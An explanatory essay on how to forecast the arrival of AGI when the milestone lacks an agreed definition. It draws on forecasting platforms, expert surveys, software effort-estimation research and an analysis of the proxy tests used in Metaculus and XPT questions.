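# Estimating the time to an AI milestone that has not been defined

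## What is being forecast when a milestone has no agreed definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence is an equally loose term for one that far surpasses them. Researchers, investors and governments want to know when such systems will arrive, and many people have offered dates, but nobody has settled what either term requires. Software engineers face a similar problem when clients want a delivery date before deciding what the program must do, but they can ask the client to decide, while people forecasting AGI have no one to ask.

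Some of the most cited dates come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can register and forecast future events. Three of its questions concern milestones, which are levels of AI capability whose first arrival people are trying to date. For the weak AGI question, forecasters predict when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear, as judged by four tests. For the strong AGI question, they predict when the first "general" system will appear, as judged by harder tests, including robotics. For the superintelligence question, they predict how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In the second half of 2026, the forecasts were as follows.

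| Question | Median | Interquartile range | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | about 1,800 |
| Strong AGI | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 | about 1,900 |
| Superintelligence, counted from weak AGI | 28.1 months | 8.45 to 117 months | 357 |

The median is the date with even odds of arrival before or after it, and the interquartile range holds the middle half of the probability. For weak AGI, the crowd therefore gave a one-in-four chance of arrival by 23 September 2026 and a one-in-four chance of arrival after 1 November 2029. Even with perfectly calibrated interquartile ranges, half of all outcomes fall outside them, so an arrival in 2031 would not by itself discredit this forecast. The range extends about 26 months after the median and about 11 months before it. Date forecasts are usually skewed this way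 because an event can happen decades later than expected but cannot happen before the forecast is made.

Because these distributions are lopsided, their medians cannot simply be added. Adding 28.1 months to September 2027 gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the crowd expects a "general" AI system, but the median of the total usually falls later than the sum of the medians. Also, only about a fifth as many people answered the superintelligence question.

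The medians also move a good deal. In October 2025, the page for the superintelligence question, which the Metaculus user casens opened in 2021 as *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, showed a median of 32.6 months, with weak AGI at 27 September 2027. Earlier in 2026, Metaculus had weak AGI at June 2028 and strong AGI at February 2033, so the weak AGI median moved nine months later and then came back. A panel of experts surveyed in spring 2026 gave a median of 2050 for AGI. These dates differ partly because some forecasters disagree wildly about the technology, and partly because they are forecasting different things.

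### What platforms, markets and surveys ask for

On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, each user answers a question about a date by spreading probability over the possible dates. Metaculus combines these answers into an aggregate forecast, using a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Once the answer is known, users are scored under a rule meant to reward them for stating what they really believe. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that events to which the crowd gives a 70% chance happen roughly 70% of the time. This good record comes from questions that have already closed. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that accuracy on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented events.

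Scoring of this kind needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding when a question has been answered, and how. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. Its guidance for question writers calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor question and prefers one about the country's future score in a named report on freedom. By this standard, readers of a good question could agree, before and after the event, on whether the outcome satisfies the terms. "When will AGI arrive?" has the same fault as the question about collapse, so the platform's AGI questions depend on tests.

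Participants in a prediction market buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so a share that would pay one dollar and trades at 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Metaculus has no shares or stakes, but Manifold is a prediction market where people trade in a virtual currency. One Manifold question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*, copies the criteria of the strong AGI question and has shown an expected date of about 2036. The expected date is the average over all possible dates, and a modest chance of very late arrival pulls it well past the median. Two crowds with identical beliefs could therefore produce a median of 2030 on Metaculus and an average of 2036 on Manifold.

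Markets on distant events have their own weakness because they tie up traders' money until someone settles the question. Sarma and colleagues point to another distortion that affects both markets and platforms. Criteria that anyone can verify have to be narrower than the idea of AGI, and a narrower target is easier to hit, so the resulting dates are probably earlier than those from surveys that define AGI more broadly.

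An expert survey asks people chosen for their knowledge for a probability or a date, and the published figure is usually the median answer. The 2050 median comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events). The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement and, if it happened, even odds that it would come by 2050, with a 25% chance that it would come before 2039 and a 25% chance that it would come after 2065. Because the 2050 date assumes that the panel will agree, the survey implies about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and an even-odds date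 some years later than the one people are likely to quote.

### Speed, meaning and verdict

The width of an interquartile range shows how unsure forecasters are as a group, but not what they are unsure about. They may not know how fast AI will progress, what the milestone requires, or who will decide that it has been reached. Reducing one of these uncertainties may not reduce the others.

Forecasters' ignorance of how fast AI will progress is easiest to see when the milestone is clearly defined, because their errors can't then be blamed on a vague definition. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems with known answers, so a system's score on it leaves little to interpret. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls joining the institute's panel in August 2025 and then forecasting that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026.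 AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

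Forecasters would still have disagreed if they had shared a definition. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The most confident quarter gave at least 81%, and the least confident quarter gave at most 30%. Sarma and colleagues conclude that ambiguity explains some of the disagreement about AGI, but that a substantial part remains when definitions and information are held constant.

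The last prediction for the coming year in the State of AI Report 2026, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is an unusually pure example of ignorance of meaning. It reads, in full, "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that the report doesn't define the term. The omission is odd because the report is more accountable than most. It grades its own predictions every year (two of the previous ten came true, five partly did and three failed), and its rule is that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them. That rule can't be applied to a prediction with no conditions. Someone who knew every detail of what AI systems will do in 2027 still couldn't say whether this prediction will come true. Each person who repeats it supplies a reading, which is one particular meaning of "AGI".

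A milestone can still be ambiguous after its definition is written down. In the main text of one article, the Forecasting Research Institute requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In a footnote, it describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks and omits the cost limit, so a system could meet one description but not the other.

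The same survey also illustrates ignorance of the verdict, because its respondents were forecasting the majority opinion among the panelists about whether AGI exists. The definition guides that opinion but doesn't determine it. Nobody is likely to test a system on nine-tenths of the tasks in every office occupation, so the panelists will have to rely on partial evidence. A qualifying system might exist for years before half of them agree that it does, or half might agree before one exists.

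Some Manifold users forecast AGI without defining it. In a monthly poll, they vote on whether weak AGI has been achieved, and the only guidance is that a weak system need not physically manipulate the world. One market uses the poll to determine when AGI has arrived. When that market opened, a third of the poll's respondents thought it already had.

On Metaculus only the administrators can settle a question. They follow the written text where they can, declare the question ambiguous if the facts remain too uncertain, and annul it if one of its key assumptions has failed. In the last two cases forecasters receive no score. Any question settled by someone else's judgment carries resolution risk, the chance that whoever decides it will disagree with the forecaster about what happened. In a related Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether the system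 that eventually satisfies the strong AGI question will be general enough for the market's author to feel comfortable calling it AGI. They have put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, though with only seven traders this is weak evidence. The bet makes sense only because a system could pass the question's tests without being general enough to be called AGI.

### Capability, deployment and the transformation of society

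Sarma and colleagues sort the main readings of "AGI" into three stages. The first is the existence of a capability, which begins when any system has it, perhaps only inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when widely used products or workflows incorporate that capability. The third is the transformation of society, which begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labor markets, national security or relations between states on a significant scale. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast its economic effects. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may therefore both be correct.

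The time between stages is also uncertain. Productivity rose across American manufacturing two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might help speed its own deployment. So there is no standard lag for converting a date for one stage into a date for another.

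Existing definitions fall at different points along this line. "Transformative AI" originally meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which places it at the last stage. The definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, describes a capability but does not specify which tasks count or how many make "most". The weak and strong AGI questions on Metaculus require a system that someone has devised, tested and publicly announced, so a secret system would not count. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is somewhat closer to deployment because it requires commercial availability and caps the cost, but it does not require anyone to use the system.

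Definitions at the same stage can still differ. Among those that concern capability alone, some compare AI with a typical worker and others with the best experts in each field. Another, which Sarma and colleagues also list, draws on the psychology of intelligence and grades systems across ten mental domains. GPT-4 scores 27% under this definition and GPT-5 scores 57%. Wording alone can matter as much as the stage. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, but 2116 for every occupation being fully automatable.

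Such differences also affect decisions. In policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

There are four main views on how to forecast a milestone that has no agreed definition. One is that people must define the milestone before they can estimate when it will arrive. Another is that forecasters can use a list of proxy tests, which are checkable, in place of a concept that nobody can check directly. A third is that a judge can decide later whether the milestone has arrived. The last is that forecasters should replace the single milestone with several more specific targets.

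## The view that a target must be defined before it can be dated

The best support for the view that forecasters should define AGI before predicting when it will arrive comes from software engineering, where managers have learned how wrong early estimates can be.

### The cone of uncertainty

In *Software Development's Cone of Uncertainty* (2010), the consultant Steve McConnell explains the cone of uncertainty, a diagram of how far off skilled estimators can be at each stage of a software project. At the "initial concept" stage, an estimate can be four times too high or four times too low. At the next stage, approved product definition, the people in charge have agreed on a vision for the software, but estimates can still be off by a factor of two. The factor falls to 1.5 once the requirements are complete and to 1.25 once the user interface has been designed, and it keeps falling until the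 software is finished.

Take a project that will really occupy a team of five or six people for 12 months, or about 65 person-months of work. Competent people might give any estimate in these ranges:

| Stage | Multipliers | Effort in person-months | Months, if the team size is fixed | Months, if the team grows with the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial concept | 0.25x to 4x | 16 to 260 | 3 to 48 | 7.6 to 19 |
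| Approved product definition | 0.5x to 2x | 33 to 130 | 6 to 24 | 9.5 to 15.1 |
| Requirements complete | 0.67x to 1.5x | 44 to 98 | 8 to 18 | 10.5 to 13.7 |
| User interface design complete | 0.8x to 1.25x | 52 to 81 | 9.6 to 15 | 11.1 to 12.9 |

The last two columns differ because the multipliers apply to the amount of work rather than the time it takes. With a fixed team, four times the work takes four times as long, but managers usually give a bigger job to a bigger team. O'Reilly's *Schedule Estimation*, an extract from McConnell's book *Rapid Development*, gives a rule of thumb that the best schedule in months is three times the cube root of the effort in person-months. Under this rule, a fourfold error in the work changes the schedule by a factor of only about 1.6, the cube root of four. Applying the factor of four to a date therefore assumes that nobody will add staff. The multipliers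 go back to a 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm. Leanpub's *The Cone of Uncertainty* says he presented them as a personal judgment, so the reasoning behind the cone deserves more weight than its exact numbers.

McConnell argues that giving an estimator another week won't narrow a wide range, because the estimate is uncertain only to the extent that the project is. If a client has asked for a booking system but hasn't decided whether it will take payments, further study won't tell the estimator whether to price a cheap product or an expensive one. USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual*, the guide to a well-known method of estimating software costs, describes a real case in which seven project teams built a program with the same core calculations. The specification otherwise asked for little more than a "friendly user interface" and a "single-user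 file system". The teams interpreted those phrases differently, so they built different products.

The cone therefore narrows only when somebody makes a decision that rules something out, and McConnell stresses that this includes deciding what the product will not do. If the people in charge later redefine the product, the cone widens again. If they never settle on a definition, the cone becomes what McConnell calls a cloud, and estimates stay unreliable until the project ends. Even the cone's ranges are a best case, since estimators can easily do worse and can do better only by luck.

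McConnell advises against making commitments at either of the first two stages, because an estimate made then may be wrong by a factor of two to four. He would wait until about 30% of the way through the schedule. His later poster, *Cone of Uncertainty* (2018), adds that even then the team must have done the work of narrowing the range, but it also allows estimates at any stage. This position is weaker than a ban on dating undefined targets, since it permits an early estimate if its range reflects the uncertainty and nobody treats it as a promise.

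MIT OpenCourseWare's *Time and resource estimation, part 2*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates the difference with two histories of a project that ends up taking 170 person-months. In one, the estimator gives single figures, starting at 100 and rising to 135, 145 and 160 as the work proceeds. In the other, the estimator gives ranges, starting at 25 to 400 and ending at 145 to 180. The first estimator's figures are all too low, while the second's ranges all contain 170. Yet the two may have begun with the same knowledge, since 25 to 400 is 100 with the cone's multipliers applied.

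### What people mean by an estimate

The word "estimate" may be ambiguous even when the product is well defined. *Software effort estimation terminology* (Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2005) distinguishes several figures that go by that name. The most likely effort is what the developers expect to spend. The planned effort usually adds a margin for things that go wrong, and the budget may add one too. The bid is the price the company thinks will win the contract. All of these can be reasonable for the same project, but they have different chances of being too low.

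Two of the three researchers learned this when their own 2003 survey of Norwegian software companies was misread. The survey found that government projects exceeded their estimates by more than private projects did. Norway's largest morning newspaper then reported on its front page that government IT projects were overrunning by six billion kroner a year, and members of parliament cited the research as evidence of wasted money. But the survey had compared actual effort with the contractors' estimates of the most likely effort, and had not examined budgets. Because budgets typically include a margin, the budget overruns were probably much smaller. The public argued much more about whether to believe the figure than about how to manage government projects better.

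Grimstad and colleagues saw the same confusion inside one company, where they followed projects for two years. They asked for the most likely effort each time, but most of the answers were something else. Projects whose estimate was the most likely effort overran by 11% on average, while those whose estimate included a margin came in 8% under. With the margins removed, the second group had also overrun by about 10%, so the two groups had estimated about equally well. For example, a manager who expects a job to take 100 days, adds a margin of 20 and then uses 110 has either overrun by 10% or finished 8% under, depending on which number counts as the estimate.

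Changes to the product can distort the record just as much. One project in the same company appeared to have overrun by 50%, but the overrun was only 10% after the researchers allowed for functions that the team had added. Changes can also hide an error. One of the researchers had worked on a project that fell two weeks behind but still met its deadline because the team cut back on testing. An outsider would have recorded the estimate as accurate, although the team had not done all the work it covered.

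The researchers then checked whether the literature was any clearer. Only one of eight popular textbooks (McConnell's) and two of 23 research papers on the accuracy of estimates used the terms precisely enough to satisfy them. They don't show that better terminology makes estimates more accurate, and they admit that muddled textbooks may result from muddled practice as well as cause it. Their figures do show that an average error computed across several meanings of "estimate" is weak evidence of anyone's skill.

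This lesson applies to AI almost unchanged. A published date for AGI may be a median or an average, and if it comes from a company it may be closer to a plan or a bid. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive has questioned the usefulness of the term "AGI" while the company raises money on the promise of building it. A date offered in those circumstances isn't necessarily dishonest, but it should be treated as a bid and not averaged with forecasts from people who have nothing to sell. As with the project that skimped on testing, someone who predicted "AGI 2027" will look accurate if people relax their idea of AGI that year, but not because of foresight.

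### Progress without a decision

In a well-run software project, work and decisions advance together, so it is easy to credit the passage of time with narrowing the range of estimates. In AI they do not advance together, because companies can train more capable systems without anyone deciding what "AGI" requires. By McConnell's reasoning, the milestone then stays at the initial concept stage however much AI advances. Forecasters can learn more from better systems about how fast the technology is moving, but not which milestone to estimate.

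AI companies resemble the many software teams that now work in short cycles and settle the requirements at the start of each one. McConnell accepts that such teams can estimate the next cycle well, because each cycle has its own small cone of uncertainty, which may narrow within days. But these teams give up predicting what combination of cost, schedule and features they will deliver several cycles later. An AI company may know quite precisely what it wants from its next model and still have no agreed description of the system whose arrival forecasters are trying to date.

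Some evidence supports the claim that progress alone won't settle what "AGI" means. Aguilera Briones recalls that when researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, their critics largely agreed with them about what the model could do, but not about whether it counted as general intelligence. Aguilera Briones then tested the bolder claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using six approaches to defining the term. The claim held up only under the approach that measures task performance. It failed under the approaches that rank systems by level of capability, borrow from psychological testing, or measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. An economic approach was inconclusive without data on whether AI was replacing workers, and the last approach doesn't allow yes-or-no answers at all. Aguilera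 Briones did all the scoring alone and used sources from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems might fare differently. Still, the results differed because the approaches measure different things, and better AI systems won't change that.

Progress will still make the ambiguity harmless once a system satisfies the strictest reading anyone takes seriously. If progress is fast enough, AI may satisfy the lenient and strict readings within months of each other. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, thinks such a short gap is now unlikely. People could once assume that AI would satisfy the various definitions at roughly the same time, but its abilities have turned out to be very uneven, so the gaps could be large. Toner points out that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it a decade or more away.

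When a milestone is vague, the relative uncertainty about its timing may even grow as it approaches. Suppose AI will satisfy a lenient reading of "AGI" in 2027 and a strict one in 2035. For a forecaster in 1990, these were 37 and 45 years away, a difference of about a fifth, which was trivial compared with everything else the forecaster didn't know. At the end of 2026, they are about one year and nine years away. The gap is still eight years, but it now matters more than almost anything else in the forecast.

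### Where an AI milestone is unlike a software project

McConnell's advice works only if someone can decide what the target is. A software project has a customer who can choose between two products, and that choice determines which one to estimate. No one can make that choice for AGI. Aguilera Briones asks who is authorized to adopt, certify and revise the definition, and finds that this is handled informally, with the leading AI companies each circulating a definition that suits their own plans. More evidence would not force them to agree, because "intelligence" is partly a term of praise, like some of the contested words of politics and art, and people can share all the facts and still disagree about whether a system deserves it. A forecasting platform can set a definition for its own question, but that definition applies only to the people who answer the question.

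The number of developers matters too. A software estimate covers one team, whereas forecasters of an AI milestone want to know when the first of many developers will reach it. If five companies each had a 50% chance of reaching a milestone by 2030, and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 97%. Companies share ideas, suppliers and obstacles, so their chances are far from independent and the true figure would be lower, but the first should still succeed earlier than a typical company's own schedule suggests. If the milestone is undefined, the companies may also be working towards different targets, and the first to satisfy any popular interpretation can claim to have reached it.

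Software estimators also have past projects to consult. USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), a later edition of the cost-estimation guide, bases its equations on 161 completed projects. For an average program of 100,000 lines, they predict about 587 person-months of work, or 30 months for a team of 20. To make some allowance for novelty and disagreement, estimators using the center's earlier version rate how unprecedented the project is and how hard its customers, users and developers find it to work together. For a program of that size, going from the best to the worst rating on these two measures raises the estimated effort by nearly 60%. An AI milestone would surely get the worst rating on both. But that increase applies to an estimate derived from past projects, and no such estimate exists for AGI.

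Forecasters who try to build a substitute history get very different answers depending on what they count. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has explored treating the years, research effort and computing power spent on AI so far as a series of failed attempts at AGI. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if *n* attempts have all failed, the chance that at least one of the next *m* will succeed is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt, there have been 70 failures, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. If each year of one researcher's work counts instead, and the next ten years will contain as much work as all the years so far, the chance is almost 50%. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that these choices are highly subjective.

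A definition narrows an estimate less in AI than in software, because AI has no history of similar projects to consult. When a software client completes the requirements, estimators can look up what similar programs cost, and the range shrinks. The strong AGI question already has written tests, yet its interquartile range runs from 2028 to 2036. Todd's FrontierMath forecast showed that people can know exactly what a system must do without knowing how soon anyone will build it.

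The multipliers therefore don't transfer to AI, nor does the expectation that defining the milestone will reduce the error to 25%. The argument that time and effort cannot replace deciding what the milestone means still applies, as do the warning against comparing unlike estimates and McConnell's distinction between estimating and committing. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to work out scenarios rather than as single dates to optimize around, and to decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider their plans.

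### Useful forecasts of vague events

People often make useful forecasts of loosely defined events, such as recessions. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research dates American recessions, and NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* describes a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts for more than a short time. This traditional definition sets no figure for "significant". According to an NBER account from 2008, the committee looks especially at real incomes and employment but has no fixed rule about which lesser measures to consider. Few people would conclude that a forecast of a recession next year is meaningless. AGI is a harder case, though. Forecasters can learn roughly what the committee considers significant from the dates it has published for past recessions, but AGI has no earlier cases.

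The philosopher Toby Ord offers a defense that doesn't depend on precedent. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that the term "AGI" isn't useless, even though people use it in different ways and even someone with a favorite definition might struggle to name the year AI met it. Ord compares forecasters to hikers. In the LessWrong version, AGI is a cloud and superintelligence is what lies above it. Hikers can't identify the step that takes them into a cloud, but they can tell whether it is an hour or a day away, and later they will know that they have come out at the top.

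This answer works well when the milestone is far off. Ord wants to know how long people have to solve problems such as AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), and for that purpose a forecast of "probably ten to twenty years" is useful even if nobody can say which day would count. The answer is weaker once the milestone is near, because a government that has promised to act when AGI arrives, for example, needs to know what counts as its arrival. In a discussion of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that vague milestones become markedly less useful as people approach them.

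Ord replied that no crisp, verifiable definition would serve the same purpose. One candidate was the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. A forecaster who adopts it must consider the last 1%, which may include jobs that people reserve for humans because someone must bear legal responsibility or clients want a personal relationship. A few unusual jobs could then shift the forecast by years, even if the forecaster's expectations about AI's effect on the world had not changed.

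## The view that a list of tests can stand in for the concept

Question writers can accept Ord's point that no checkable definition captures everything people mean by AGI, and still write one. They think people learn more from an imperfect target that can be checked than from a faithful one that can't. They therefore replace the concept with proxy tests, which a system is unlikely to pass unless it has the abilities people care about. Similarly, driving examiners can't observe whether a learner will drive safely for the next 40 years, so they watch half an hour of junctions and parking. Some bad drivers pass and some good ones fail, but examiners can't wait for a complete account of safe driving before they license anyone.

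### From a word to a list

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "proto-question" for a question whose general meaning is clear but whose wording is too loose to settle. "When will AGI arrive?" is a proto-question. To make it usable, a writer chooses several abilities that a general system ought to have, finds an existing test of each, and sets a pass mark, usually by comparison with human scores. The writer then specifies what evidence counts and tries to close loopholes, for example by requiring one system to pass every test.

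How well a list of tests stands in for the concept of AGI depends on the probability that a system passes the whole list if AGI exists, and the probability that none does if AGI doesn't exist. Both would equal 1 for a perfect list, and both are lower for real ones. Adding tests makes it less likely that a system will pass without being general, but more likely that a general system will exist for years before anyone shows that it passes.

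Despite these errors, a list of tests lets forecasters build a track record. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 for weak AGI. That month passed without a qualifying system, so anyone can see that the median was too early. One miss proves little, but Metaculus can combine it with other results to judge the crowd's accuracy. Nobody can do the same with the "AGI 2027" prediction that Lee examined.

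### The weak AGI question, test by test

The weak AGI question requires a single system that can pass four tests that the question's author considered easy for a typical college-educated person. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted three of them as passed in February 2026. His count is a reasonable summary, but each of the three passes is open to dispute.

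In a Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. The weak AGI question requires a system that could reliably pass the kind of Turing test that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, four judges in the 2018 final each questioned every program for 25 minutes, alongside a human rival, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The essay, written in 2023, predicts that this will be the hardest of the four tests because judges can keep probing any weakness they find. A program must also hide its strengths, because, as the creator of the 2018 winner remarked, someone who gave the exact population of Norway wouldn't seem very human.

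The organizers no longer hold the Loebner Prize contest, so the administrators had to declare a separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), ambiguous. The weak AGI question is safer because it accepts any test of the same type, but somebody must decide which experiments are similar enough. Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test. In the experiment usually cited for this claim, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to act like one. However, as a trader pointed out in the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, the chats lasted only five minutes. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds that people still disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test.

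Winograd schemas are sentences with a pronoun that readers can interpret only by knowing something about the world. In "The sofa wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide", the word "it" means the sofa, but changing "wide" to "narrow" makes it mean the door. To pass, a system must score at least 90% on a robust set of these problems, such as WinoGrande, which excludes items that programs could guess from word associations. Mollick was generous in crediting GPT-3 with passing this test, since it scored just under 90% on the original schemas and less than 80% on WinoGrande when it came out in 2020. Far stronger models have followed, and it would be surprising if this test were still an obstacle.

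The system must reach the 75th percentile of human candidates on the mathematics section of the SAT, an exam for American college applicants, working from images of the exam pages. Mollick credited GPT-4 with passing, and Blockchain.News puts it at the 90th percentile on the SAT. The test's original wording also required the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT papers. Companies train language models on much of the public internet, which surely contains more than ten, and they rarely disclose exactly what they used. On a strict reading, a model that can do the mathematics may therefore fail because its training data included too many SAT papers.

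The remaining test is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game in which the player explores an underground temple. Players must cross a room full of hazards to fetch a key before they score any points, so a program that learns from its score gets almost no guidance at first. To pass, a system must learn the game from the screen image and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of practice. Specialized programs have explored the temple, but only after much more practice. Mollick counted this test as unmet.

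All four passes must come from one "unified" system, to exclude a bundle of separate programs each built for one test. The system should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress and identify objects while playing the game. Mollick's three passes came from three different models, so they don't by themselves show that any one system had passed all three tests. A single current model could probably pass all three, because newer models have kept the older ones' abilities with language and mathematics.

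In July 2026, five months after Mollick's count, Metaculus still listed the question as open, though a school exam and the video game Montezuma's Revenge were by then poor guides to what AI could do. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a model that scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Within days, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra then formalized and verified it. Whoever listed Montezuma's Revenge among the things ordinary graduates find easy can hardly have expected AI to propose a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem before passing that test.

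Montezuma's Revenge is probably within reach of current systems. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in which players receive no instructions and must work out the goal. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of the levels. A model that learns new games this efficiently has a good chance at Montezuma's Revenge, although success isn't guaranteed because that game also requires well-timed jumps.

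A system meets a list of tests only when it passes the last one, so the date for the list is the latest of the dates for the separate tests. If each of four tests had an independent 50% chance of being passed by a certain year, the chance that all four would be passed by then would be only about 6%. The chances aren't independent, because better AI helps with all four tests, but the date still depends on the slowest one. The crowd's median of September 2027 is therefore largely a forecast of when somebody will bother to show that a large model can play an old game and when Metaculus' administrators will accept the other three results, though neither event would show much about the progress of AI.

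### Two harder lists

In the wording that Manifold copied, the tests in the strong AGI question need only be "completable by at least some humans", which sets a much higher bar than tests a typical graduate could complete. They include a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favor the humans and expose the machine. One successful demonstration is enough if Metaculus' administrators think the test was well designed.

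The system must also be able to control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, it must solve 90% of the job-interview-level ones, with one answer per problem. The requirement for a single unified system applies here too.

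The Forecasting Research Institute used a third list in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 forecasting possible catastrophes. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* places the XPT question on "advanced AI" between the two Metaculus questions in difficulty. The XPT question keeps three of the abilities in the strong AGI question and replaces the model car with the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

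| | Weak AGI | XPT advanced AI | Strong AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Loebner-type Turing test | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on Winograd schemas; 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | High competency on questions from diverse fields | 90% average on MMLU, at least 75% in each subject |
| Programming | None | High competency on interview-level APPS problems | 90% on interview-level APPS problems |
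| Action | Montezuma's Revenge, 24 rooms in under 100 hours | Learning Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours or less | Assembling a model car |
| Median at the end of October 2022 | 2028 | 2060 (superforecasters), 2046 (experts) | 2040 |

Anyone who expects the strong list in 2040 should expect the easier XPT list no later than that. Yet the superforecasters put the XPT list 20 years after the date the Metaculus crowd gave for the strong one. The two groups' disagreement about the speed of AI progress evidently outweighed the difference between the lists. Discussing a written target didn't reliably bring forecasts closer together either. Over the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates shrank by 38%, but the spread among the AI specialists, of whom there were only nine, grew by 35%.

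The superforecasters' 90% range for the XPT list, from 2035 to 2120, now looks too late. At least three of the list's four abilities, all but possibly the long Turing test, seem to be within reach of models sold in 2026. Because the list is written down, critics can make this objection ability by ability, which they could not do with a forecast of "AGI".

### How written questions fail

Turning concepts into tests takes skill, and people make the same kinds of mistakes repeatedly. Forecasters who had written many questions about AI published a classification of six such mistakes, with examples.

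| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A key term has several meanings | A question about "AGI", or about software with no "hardcoded knowledge" |
| Underspecification | The rules don't cover some possible outcomes | A question depends on a journal article finding that software transcribes speech better than people, and the article finds this only for some kinds of speech |
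| Spurious resolution | An event fits the wording but not the intention | A question concerns a deadly incident in the contested South China Sea, and a warship runs over a fishing boat by accident |
| Trivial pathways | The answer depends mostly on something irrelevant | The date of superhuman play at Angry Birds depends on whether any capable team bothers to try |
| Failed parameter tuning | A badly chosen threshold makes the answer uninformative | A question requires AI to be able to do 100% of jobs, so one odd occupation can decide the date |
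| Incentive problems | Forecasters score best by misreporting their beliefs | Nobody would be around to collect a reward for predicting the end of the world |

The weak AGI question avoids the crudest of these problems, since nobody has to interpret the word "AGI" to settle it. But its Atari test has become a trivial pathway, much like Angry Birds. The question is also underspecified for today's models, which can write and run programs. If a language model wrote its own program to play Montezuma's Revenge, administrators might disagree about whether this was a single system or the kind of bundle that the question excludes.

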